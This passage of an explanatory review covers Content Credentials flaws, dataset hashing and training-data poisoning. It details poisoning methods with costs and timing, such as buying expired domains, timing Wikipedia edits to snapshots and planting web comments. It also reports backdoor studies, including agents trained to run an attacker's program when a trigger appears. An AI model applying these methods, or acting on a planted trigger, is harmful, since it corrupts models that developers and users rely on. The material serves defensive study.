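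C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy. Validators may check only by asking the certificate authority about the specific certificate, which gives the authority some information about which pictures people are looking at. A validator could download the full list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but the specifications forbid that. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that this is backwards for privacy, and they seem to be right about this.

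C2PA also recommends that the signing device fetch its certificate's status and store it in the manifest, which shows that the certificate was good when the camera signed. This would not have helped with the pug image, because the certificate was still good on the day Horshack used it. When a flaw is discovered only after signing, someone has to check the certificate's status again later.

An attacker can also replace a photograph's timestamp. The camera's signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so the file still passes validation after the swap. Validators then display the new date as if it were the original. An honest time-stamping service gives only the current time, so the easiest attack is to make an old picture look recent. The new timestamp is accurate, because the signature did exist by that date,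 but people read it as the date of the photograph.

The standard lets a signer leave a range of the file out of the hash so that someone can later remove private details, such as a location, but this leaves the range unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put its GPS coordinates there. The team changed the coordinates in a signed photograph, and a validator called Proofmode Verify accepted the file and displayed the false location. The team proposes using extra signatures to handle the removal of private details instead.

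Content Credentials can also fail without an attacker. Arizona's Secretary of State piloted them, and one image from the pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. C2PA had explained that this can happen because a credential without a trusted timestamp stops validating when its certificate expires, unless someone adds a timestamp before then. In an earlier security document, C2PA had promised that validators could keep accepting manifests indefinitely, even after a certificate expired, but that evidently depends on steps a government office can miss.

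The verdict that the system meets none of its goals needs some qualification. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound, and a stranger who repaints Marek's bridge still can't keep his credential, because the hash detects the change. Claim integrity fails in their analysis because an attacker with a compromised key can forge a credential that validators accept. That is a serious failure for a newspaper or a court, where somebody may have a strong motive to obtain such a key. It matters much less to someone who wants to know whether a holiday photograph has been retouched.

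C2PA doesn't appear to have published a reply. The answers it published in September 2025, seven months before the analysis, address some of the same complaints. In them, C2PA defends the certificates as a technology that has been used for 30 years, and distinguishes the specifications from products that implement them badly. The first point is true, but the objection is to how C2PA combined the parts. Bad implementation explains some of the disagreements between validators, but not the missing revocation checks, because the specifications allow validators to skip them.

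To have their products certified, makers must sign an agreement and supply evidence that the products comply, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that the certification programme relied largely on makers' own reports, without anyone examining the product or its source code. Their study covered an early version, 0.1. Some of their suggestions have since gone into the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specifications, but they say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

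### When a credential deserves high confidence

Researchers at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, reached an almost equally cautious conclusion about cameras in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). They studied three ways to trace a picture's origin: a signed manifest; a watermark, which is an invisible pattern in the pixels that software can read; and a fingerprint, a kind of hash that stays roughly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture.

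They listed 60 combinations of results that these checks could give for one file. Only 20 justified high confidence, and in all 20, either the file has a manifest that passes every check or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Fingerprints never gave high confidence, because they match pictures that are merely similar.

High confidence here means that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signer's statements are unchanged. For the statements to be accurate as well, Young and colleagues also require that a trusted company both generated the picture and signed it on its own secure servers. If Microsoft's servers generate a picture of a pug and label it as AI-generated, the label is reliable because the company that wrote it also made the picture.

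A camera can't meet that condition. The flood happens outside the camera, and the person using it may want to deceive. Young and colleagues therefore conclude that high-confidence results aren't feasible when a conventional offline device adds the credential. On an ordinary computer, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware can prevent the owner from copying the secret key, but does far less to stop the wrong program from using it. Phones are more secure because they can detect tampering with the operating system and isolate the signing program. Security varies among dedicated cameras, and some expensive models have secure chips.

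They recommend a secure enclave, a part of the chip that the owner can't interfere with, but warn that its output is only as trustworthy as its input. In the Nikon case, for example, Horshack didn't need to extract the key because he could get the camera to sign a picture from elsewhere. An enclave that protected only the key would still have signed the pug picture. The protection has to extend from the sensor to the signature, and even then it doesn't cover what is put in front of the lens.

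Microsoft sells cloud services, so a report that favours signing in the cloud suits its business, though the technical argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Young and colleagues don't want to abandon offline cameras. People who film abuses in places without internet access need credentials as much as anyone. From version 2.3, the standard lets a certificate record how secure the signing device is, and Young and colleagues want validators to show this to viewers.

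They also describe a scenario much like Horshack's, in which an attacker signs an AI-generated picture with a stolen certificate and adds the assertion that a camera captured it. A good validator will raise a warning if somebody has discovered and reported the theft. Otherwise it will show the picture as genuine. Nikon could revoke its certificates within weeks because Horshack published what he had done, whereas a forger would have had good reason to keep quiet.

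### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

If a picture has both a manifest and a watermark, a validator could compare them, but Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) knew of no deployed system that did. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, they produced files with a valid manifest that described the picture as edited by a person, while a watermark in the pixels identified it as AI-generated. The manifest and the watermark each passed their own check.

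The researchers generated 500 pictures with an open image model and used them to build four sets: pictures with neither signal, with only a watermark, with only a manifest, and with both. In the last set, the manifest could be honest, or it could mislead by describing the file as edited and leaving out the field that declares an AI origin. They also signed compressed, cropped and simulated-screenshot copies of the 500 watermarked pictures, which added 1,500 files for a total of 3,500.

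The watermark had 256 bits, and the detector counted it as present if at least 75% of them matched. An unmarked picture should match about half the bits by chance. If its bits behave like coin flips, the odds of it reaching 75% and causing a false alarm are far below one in a trillion. A rule that compared the watermark with the manifest sorted all 3,500 files correctly.

That perfect score is less impressive because the researchers had added the watermarks themselves and knew what to look for. They also signed the files with a certificate they had made themselves, which is not on C2PA's trust list, so a strict validator would have flagged the signer as unknown. C2PA's guidance for implementers requires newly created content to declare its source type, so a product that follows it can't omit the field when it generates a picture. The gap is in products that receive an existing picture and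 report only what they did to it.

The comparison is still worth making because it takes little effort and catches false claims that neither check can catch alone. But it depends on the watermark, and the pug picture would have passed if its watermark had been missing or damaged. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used labels like C2PA's.

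A validator also can't determine from a contradiction which signal is correct. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to erase something trivial, such as a speck in the sky. The tool accurately records that AI modified the picture. A validator that shows only the label "AI" will then discredit a real photograph, perhaps of something the attacker wants people to doubt. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers the original picture and marking the part that changed.

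### Choosing training pictures by credential

C2PA has grown quickly. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* reports that the wider movement behind Content Credentials has more than 6,000 members and affiliates. But a credential helps a reader, or a developer collecting pictures, only if it is still in the file when they get it. C2PA acknowledges that platforms may routinely remove or corrupt credentials, and that this is common on social media. A platform that resizes Marek's picture changes its bits, so the hash no longer matches even though the bridge looks the same. A watermark can lead back to a stored copy of the manifest, but only if somebody added the watermark and a service still has the copy.

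Where credentials do survive, platforms present them in very different ways, and Young and colleagues leave the effect on viewers to further research. The danger is that people start to treat a missing credential as a sign of fraud. C2PA's explainer begins its answer to whether people should distrust such media with "Maybe", and adds that the standard isn't meant to create two tiers of media. But if most credentials disappear before a picture reaches the reader, a missing credential is very weak evidence about the picture.

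Suppose a developer has a million captioned pictures from the web, of which 600,000 are photographs and 400,000 are AI-generated. Suppose also that 2% of the photographs still have a valid camera credential, and one in 10,000 of the AI-generated pictures has a false one. If the developer keeps only pictures with a camera credential, 12,000 photographs and 40 AI-generated pictures remain. The AI-generated share falls from 40% to about 0.3%, but the developer loses 98% of the photographs.

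These figures are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same conclusion. The filter is very good at removing AI-generated images, but it also discards 98% of the real photographs. The ones it keeps won't be a fair sample, because they will come disproportionately from people with new and expensive cameras and from websites that don't alter files.

The filter improves the captions much less. Models that connect pictures with language learn from pairs of pictures and captions, so if a photograph shows a flood in one city and its caption names another, the model learns a false connection. If 5% of captions are wrong, and people with signing cameras write captions no more carefully than others, about 600 of the 12,000 photographs will have a wrong caption, 15 times the number of AI-generated pictures that got through the filter. A developer who wants accurate captions has to check them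 or choose publishers who do.

A credential can indirectly help with accuracy. If a news agency with good fact-checkers signs its pictures and captions, a developer can trust them as much as the agency deserves to be trusted. A certificate that identifies only a camera model doesn't help in this way, because careful and careless people buy the same cameras. Under C2PA, a credential can also include the owner's wishes about AI training, which have no bearing on accuracy but may matter to a developer for other reasons.

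A validator's verdict on an image can change after the download, as it did for the pug when Nikon revoked the certificates and for the Arizona image when its credential stopped validating. A developer who collected the pug picture in September 2025 and recorded only that it was "valid" would have no reason to check it again. Keeping the whole manifest, with the certificate and the date of the check, would let the developer search the collection for Nikon's revoked certificates and remove the picture before the next training run.

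## Hashes and snapshots in web-scale training data

Many large datasets for training image models are lists of web links with captions, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. LAION-5B, published by the non-profit LAION, lists more than five billion link-caption pairs, and the linked images total several hundred terabytes. Storing them all would be expensive, and republishing them would raise privacy and copyright problems.

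*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to tamper with training data collected from the web. An attacker could replace the pictures that a dataset links to, or edit Wikipedia shortly before its regular snapshot, the copy that developers download for training. Checking a picture against a hash of the original reveals the replacement, but a hash of the snapshot will match even if the snapshot contains the attacker's edit. The paper's measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and some of the datasets have since changed.

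### Buying the websites behind the links

People rent web addresses, or domains, and if an owner stops paying, somebody else can register the domain and decide what every old link to it returns. Suppose a dataset links to a photograph on an orchard's website with the caption "apple harvest", and the orchard then closes and loses its domain. The new owner can put any picture at the same link. The dataset still contains the old caption, so a model trained on it learns that the new picture shows an apple harvest. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the dataset and the person who downloads the pictures see different things.

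"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" checked every domain in ten datasets to find those that had expired and were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 or 75,000 images respectively. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

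The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged about 15 million requests a month. Many requests had nothing to do with the datasets, so the researchers counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's links on those domains, including some on all six, and if at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. Even by this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They answered every request with an error message, so nobody received a false picture.

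They tested the effect by training a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text, on a copy of LAION-400M that they had altered on their own computers. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains cheap enough to buy. They then replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated picture. Each set of 1,000 was only 0.00025% of the dataset, but the trained model gave the unrelated picture the intended label in six of the ten cases. The same method made a safety filter flag nine out of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. The 60% success rate is only a rough figure, because each test used ten pictures and there was a single training run.

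Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset whose original pictures they had, one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found no attack in LAION-400M either, but that search was less thorough because about 183 million pictures had changed and they could examine only a few thousand domains. They could easily have missed an attack on a handful of small websites.

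### What a hash check throws away

Whoever compiles a list can prevent the swap by publishing a hash of each picture next to its link. The download program hashes what it receives and discards any picture that doesn't match, including the one from the orchard's new owner.

Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only on datasets without hashes, a standard protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked hashes, and that three new ones had appeared without them after the findings were first published. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, did have hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

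After the researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, six datasets added hashes, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. DataComp CommonPool, a larger list of 12.8 billion pairs, followed in April 2023. *DataComp* (2023) describes its hash field as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had downloaded the DataComp lists over 2.2 million times, and that each user still had to fetch the pictures from the web.

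Developers were still downloading images from dataset links in 2026. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of the DataComp links in an img2dataset crawl had returned a file by April. Those files may not be the originals, so the hashes are still useful for checking them.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as the resizing that broke the credential on Marek's photograph. A website may compress its pictures so they load faster, crop them for a new layout or replace them with sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues measured how many pictures a hash check would reject from the Conceptual Captions dataset, using a copy of the pictures from 2018. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8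 million available pictures. Nearly all of these were probably harmless, since the researchers had found no attack on that dataset.

Reviewing 1.8 million changed pictures by hand to approve the harmless ones would take 2,500 hours at five seconds each, and LAION-5B is more than a thousand times larger than Conceptual Captions. Perceptual hashes, like the fingerprints in Microsoft's study, tolerate harmless changes and would keep more of the data. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider these hashes a real defence. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hash check optional because, as the researchers put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

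A hash protects only the copy it was computed from. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) dates LAION's hashes to March 2023, the year after LAION released the list. If someone had swapped a picture before LAION saved the copy it hashed, the check would now accept the replacement and reject the original.

### An edit timed for the Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages, so developers use the snapshots that Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, publishes regularly. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, so a false sentence added at a random time will rarely end up in a snapshot. But a vandal who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can edit it just before then, an attack that Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

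At the time of the study, the English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in the order of their ID numbers, which took nearly a day and went at about the same speed each time. An attacker could therefore predict when a snapshot would reach article i:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_{i,prev} − t_{0,prev}),

where t_0 is the time the new snapshot starts, and the terms marked "prev" are the corresponding times for the previous one. If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 14:20, and the new one also starts at midnight, the attacker should expect it at about 14:20 and make the edit shortly before. Wikimedia published the starting times. It didn't publish the time at which it copied each article, but the attacker could work that out from which edits had got into the last snapshot.

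Without editing Wikipedia, the researchers compared their predicted snapshot times with past snapshots and measured how quickly editors had reverted other people's edits over 18 months. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for uncertainty about the earlier snapshot, they concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. About 32% of reversions took longer than that.

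An edit must be made before the snapshot reaches the article, but making it too early gives editors time to undo it. The final estimate counts an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest moment the snapshot could have reached the article and lasted until the latest. With the best timing, 6.5% of edits would succeed. In the other languages studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

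The 6.5% figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed Wikipedia edit gets into a snapshot, about one in fifteen. If an editor removes the edit too soon, the attacker can try again. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that edit rate limits and bans on troublesome users would probably prevent anyone from rewriting 6.5% of the site.

If the edit succeeds, the snapshot will contain the false version "forever", in the researchers' words, even if an editor corrects the live article an hour later. A hash of the snapshot can't reveal the edit, because the edit was already there when anyone first computed the hash. The orchard's picture could be compared with an earlier version because it changed after the compiler had seen it, but the snapshot has no earlier version. Every developer who downloads the snapshot and checks its hash will still get the false sentence.

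### Giving editors time to respond

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences that depend on timing. In one, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit. Editors on the English Wikipedia took an average of 2.5 hours to remove a false sentence. At that rate, the chance that the snapshot would copy the article before the sentence was removed is 2.5/24, or about 10%. The attacker could raise that chance by using several accounts to restore the sentence each time an editor removes it.

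The more thorough defence is to copy each article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime before publishing the snapshot. According to the researchers, editors catch about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting would cut the share that survives from half to a tenth. Waiting helps only if someone notices the error, so the remaining tenth would include plausible falsehoods and edits to articles that few people watch.

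A developer can get a similar benefit by using a later snapshot that includes each article's full history. *WPTokens* (2026) used such a file from the French Wikipedia, dated 1 April 2026, to study how people write articles. If version 7 of an article has the same hash as version 5, somebody has restored the earlier text and undone version 6. The dataset leaves both the undone edit and the restoration out of its record of changes to the text. Here the hash helps to remove errors because it reveals an editor's decision. But if the snapshot was taken between a false edit and its removal, the false version is the latest one in the file. A restoration also shows only that somebody preferred the earlier text, which may have been the wrong one.

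### Poison that was there before the crawl

Wikipedia is now a small part of most training sets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training data for BERT, an early Google language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies pages from across the web. Nobody compiles a trusted version of those pages first, so there is no earlier hash to compare them with.

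Graf and colleagues estimated how often false text in public comments would reach a training set through this archive. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of pages. When they simulated replacing comments with their own text, 71.9% of the insertions survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those also passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13% of documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. They posted no comments on real websites, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters that might remove the text before the crawler copies the page. A comment that remains is part of the copy, so any hash computed afterwards covers it.

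Common Crawl has stored some deliberately bad material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources. Most were nonsense from "tarpits", mazes of generated pages meant to waste a crawler's time. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers checked the archived pages against Common Crawl's recorded hashes and ran them through published filters. Ten of the 14 Poison Fountain documents were code, and all ten passed the filter for StarCoder2, a model that writes programs.

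Fourteen documents are very few in an archive of billions of pages, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on them. But the filter seems to accept such code routinely. It kept 93.6% of a larger sample from Poison Fountain, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The researchers read 164 of the poisoned programs and found mistakes in 66.5% of them. The filter mainly checks whether a file looks like well-formed code, and the hash checks whether the file has changed, so neither would detect a program that does the wrong thing.

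Hashes can find bad material if people have already examined it and recorded what it is. In December 2023 LAION withdrew LAION-5B after a researcher at Stanford found links to suspected child sexual abuse images. Child protection organisations and the Stanford researcher then gave LAION lists of hashes of known images and links. LAION had computed hashes of its own pictures because of a study by Carlini and colleagues. It compared the lists with these hashes and removed 2,236 links before re-releasing the dataset in August 2024. Many of the links were probably dead by then. The links had been in the dataset from the beginning, so a hash check at download would have accepted the pictures as unchanged.

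Blocking documents by hash would fail against Poison Fountain, which writes a new document for every request. Common Crawl's 14 captures of it were all different, so a list of the first 13 hashes would not have caught the last one.

### Official advice on hashes and accuracy

C2PA, the industry group behind the camera credentials, defines data poisoning in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* as either adding malicious data to a training set or modifying the data already there. As a remedy, it offers a signed credential containing the dataset's hash, which a developer can use to verify that the set "has not been modified". This detects additions and changes made after someone signs the dataset, but any malicious data already in it at signing will pass the check.

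C2PA therefore claims too much when it adds that a model trained on protected data and software can make "secure predictions". Its guidance is more useful for tracing where data came from, because a dataset's credential can list each file as an ingredient with its own credential. A developer who learns that one source was bad can then find its files. C2PA also recommends signing the finished model, because someone could alter its parameters, the numbers set during training, without changing the data.

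| When the alteration happens | Example | Does a hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | A vandal edits an article just before the snapshot | No, the first hash already includes the edit |
| Between collection and download | The new owner of a domain swaps a picture | Yes, if the compiler hashed the original and the downloader checks |
| In storage | An intruder changes captions on the developer's server | Yes, if the intruder can't also replace the stored hash |
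| After training | Someone alters the model's parameters | A hash of the model does, but a hash of the data doesn't |

In May 2025 the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI data. CISA's announcement, *AI Data Security*, says data security has a critical role in ensuring the accuracy of AI results. The full text, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published, is more careful about accuracy. The agencies recommend that developers keep an "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes", so that nobody can secretly manipulate the data and investigators can trace harmful changes. Separately, they ask developers to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and to sign it as part of that process. They also quote earlier advice that the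 information in a content credential is not enough on its own to determine whether content is "true".

The agencies are much more specific about security than about accuracy. They name the signature standards to use and tell developers to abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check. To find false material, they suggest fact-checking, comparing sources and looking for unusual data. They admit that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering it out at web scale, which fairly reflects the state of the technology. They advise organisations that can't do the necessary checks not to use web-crawled data for now.

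Their advice also covers some of the harmless changes that make a hash stop matching. When a developer resizes or crops a picture and keeps the result, the agencies recommend storing it as a new entry with a note of what changed, so that the new file has its own hash and the original stays available for comparison. When a picture changes on somebody else's website, the agencies ask the dataset's compiler to review the new version or remove it, which is again difficult because there are so many pictures.

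For crawled pages, the agencies repeat a suggestion from Carlini and colleagues to trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. But websites copy captions from each other, so the same wrong caption can appear on many of them. The rule would also reject an accurate caption that appears only once.

### Labels flipped before anyone signs them

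Harrison Dahme, a partner at the venture capital firm Hack VC, has proposed a stricter system of signatures. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a model to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. He then relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which was 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks used in training. The resulting model classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test as cars, averaged over three training runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

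The unchanged accuracy is a little odd. Trucks were 2.7% of the recordings, so if the original model had recognised most of them, a poisoned model that got nearly all of them wrong should have scored at least two points lower. Either the original model was already poor at recognising trucks, or it mistook them for something other than cars, or the poisoned model did better on other vehicles. Dahme attributes the lack of a visible drop to ordinary variation between training runs. The overall score was a poor guide anyway, because a model that answered "car" every time would have scored about 84%.

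To prevent such attacks, Dahme would have each stage of the work sign its output. He would also commit to the whole dataset with a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. For each recording, the system computes

ℓ_i = SHA-256(id_i ‖ y_i ‖ h_i^wav ‖ h_i^feat),

where id_i identifies the recording, y_i is its label, the two h terms are hashes of the sound file and of the processed version that the model uses, and ‖ means joining them end to end. The system then hashes these results in pairs, hashes the new results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. Someone signs the root and can publish it on a blockchain or another append-only log. Changing any label changes the root, so the training program can compare roots before it starts and stop if they differ. To prove that one recording belongs to a set of 9,600 takes only about 14 hashes.

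This works well against an intruder who edits the labels after the signing. But Dahme's list of possible attackers also includes a malicious insider and a compromised labelling company, and the system computes the root only after the labels exist. If the labelling company marks a truck as "car" before the developer computes and signs the root, the training program will find that the roots match and train on the false label.

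The labelling company's signature would still show who had supplied the false labels once somebody discovered them. The developer could discover them by listening to a sample of the recordings, or by checking the model's results separately for each type of vehicle. In his comparison of defences, Dahme says that these separate results can catch flipped labels, although he concludes that only cryptographic protections are reliable. In his experiment, a developer who checked the results for trucks would have seen that the model got almost all of them wrong.

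## Poisoned documents that were in the training data from the start

Dahme's mislabelled trucks were fairly easy to find because anyone can recognise a truck in a recording. False medical documents are harder to find because only a reader who knows medicine will recognise them. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University planted false medical articles in a training set before they trained any model on it.

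### Vaccine misinformation in the Pile

Alber and colleagues used the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used to train language models. TechSpot reported that the researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and that the Pile held more than 14 million references to them. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write articles containing false medical claims, then replaced some of the genuine text with these articles, at first 0.5% or 1% of the material on a subject. Models trained on the altered data produced more misinformation about that subject and more harmful text about other medical subjects.

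The researchers then tested much smaller amounts of misinformation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, unrelated to the tokens that UMA's voters stake. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to the passage Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost $5 in total to generate. Replacing the same share of the 2 trillion tokens used to train the largest Llama 2 model would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

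Clinicians judged harm by reading the models' answers, without knowing which model had produced them, and marking passages that could hurt a patient. The researchers wrote the prompts to draw out bad answers, so the 4.8% figure doesn't show how much more often an ordinary patient would get harmful advice.

Tangermann writes that a model poisoned at this level "falls apart", which is far too strong for a 4.8% increase. The statistical evidence at the lowest dose is also not very strong. Carew, who summarised the study for other physicians, gives a p-value of 0.038, so a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time even if the poison did nothing. He also notes that the researchers used only one training dataset. The results at larger doses make it likely that the effect is real, but its size at 0.001% is uncertain.

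The poisoned models matched the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions from across medicine, so few of the questions would touch on the planted claims. A model can also pick the right option in an exam but still write something dangerous when asked an open question. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, which kept roughly its usual benchmark scores after further training on poisoned medical data.

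Alber and colleagues also tried to repair their models with better prompts and further training on good answers, but neither worked. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls having experts screen the training data impractical and prohibitively expensive. A doctor who spent one minute on each of the 14 million references in the Pile would need more than 100 working years.

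### Checking answers against a medical knowledge graph

The defence that did work checks the model's answers rather than its training data. A program picks out the medical claims in an answer, looks for them in a knowledge graph and flags any it can't match. The graph is a database of medical concepts and the known relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital system, says the program runs in close to real time on ordinary consumer hardware and doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer.

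The program caught 91.9% of the harmful passages in the test, a measure called recall. A review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that 81.3% of the passages the program flagged were harmful, a measure called precision. That is slightly higher than the precision of about 80.3% implied by the review's figures for recall and F1, a combined score of 85.7%.

Precision would be much lower in a hospital, where most answers are harmless. If half the test passages were harmful, a precision of 80.3% would mean that the program wrongly flagged about 22.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if a hospital's model gave 10,000 answers and 200 were harmful, the program would catch 184 of them but also flag about 2,200 harmless answers. A clinician would have to check about 13 flagged answers, on average, to find a harmful one. Checking that many may be worthwhile for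 drug doses but would be tiresome for everything else.

The graph also has to be correct and up to date. If it lacks a new treatment, the program will flag accurate advice about that treatment, and if it contains an error, the program will pass answers that repeat it. But unlike a hash or signature, the program compares claims with medical knowledge from outside the training set.

### 250 documents at every model size

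Alber and colleagues measured their poison as a share of the training data, which suggests that an attacker needs more of it for a bigger model. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that the success of one kind of attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

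The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but the attack didn't work with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model, even though the poison's share of the data was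 more than twenty times smaller.

Two other experiments gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, researchers gave a finished chatbot further training to make it obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

Nobody has shown that a fixed number of documents, such as 250, is enough to teach a model a false medical claim regardless of the collection's size. Gibberish after a strange trigger is probably one of the easiest things to teach, because no other document in the collection shows what should follow that trigger. A false claim about vaccines is contradicted by all the accurate text about vaccines, and a larger collection contains more of that text.

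Souly and colleagues also put the poison straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get it there. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, placing 250 documents would require attempts on about 190,000 pages, though automated tools could make that many. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

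### Planted preferences, actions and facts

Experiments in 2026 filled some of these gaps, with results that depended a great deal on what the attacker wanted the model to learn.

Graf and colleagues tried to plant brand preferences in language models, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which 0.1% of the tokens came from short exchanges praising one brand. The largest model preferred the promoted brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, which is further training on clean examples of questions and good answers, reduced that gap from 19 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, while the largest kept less than 15%.

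A planted action survived later training much better. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary-looking documents to train agents (models that run commands on a computer) to run an attacker's program when they saw a trigger. The poison was again 0.1% of the original training data, and all later training was clean. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each test prompt and counted a success if it ran the program at least once. The success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the program, and their scores on general tests were within a point of a clean model's.

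In larger models, the planted preference faded after later training, but the planted action remained. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting the false rule it has learned. The brand preference may have faded because questions about products and health are common in ordinary training. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the two experiments also differ in other ways, including their recipes for the later training.

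The action needed far more than 250 documents. With a rarer trigger, 2,500 documents produced it on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run, versus 20% at a dose 200 times larger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also finds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. The near-constant number in the 2025 study's title is therefore safest to read as a finding about simple backdoors.

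Planting false facts in a model does not require a trigger. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight models 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

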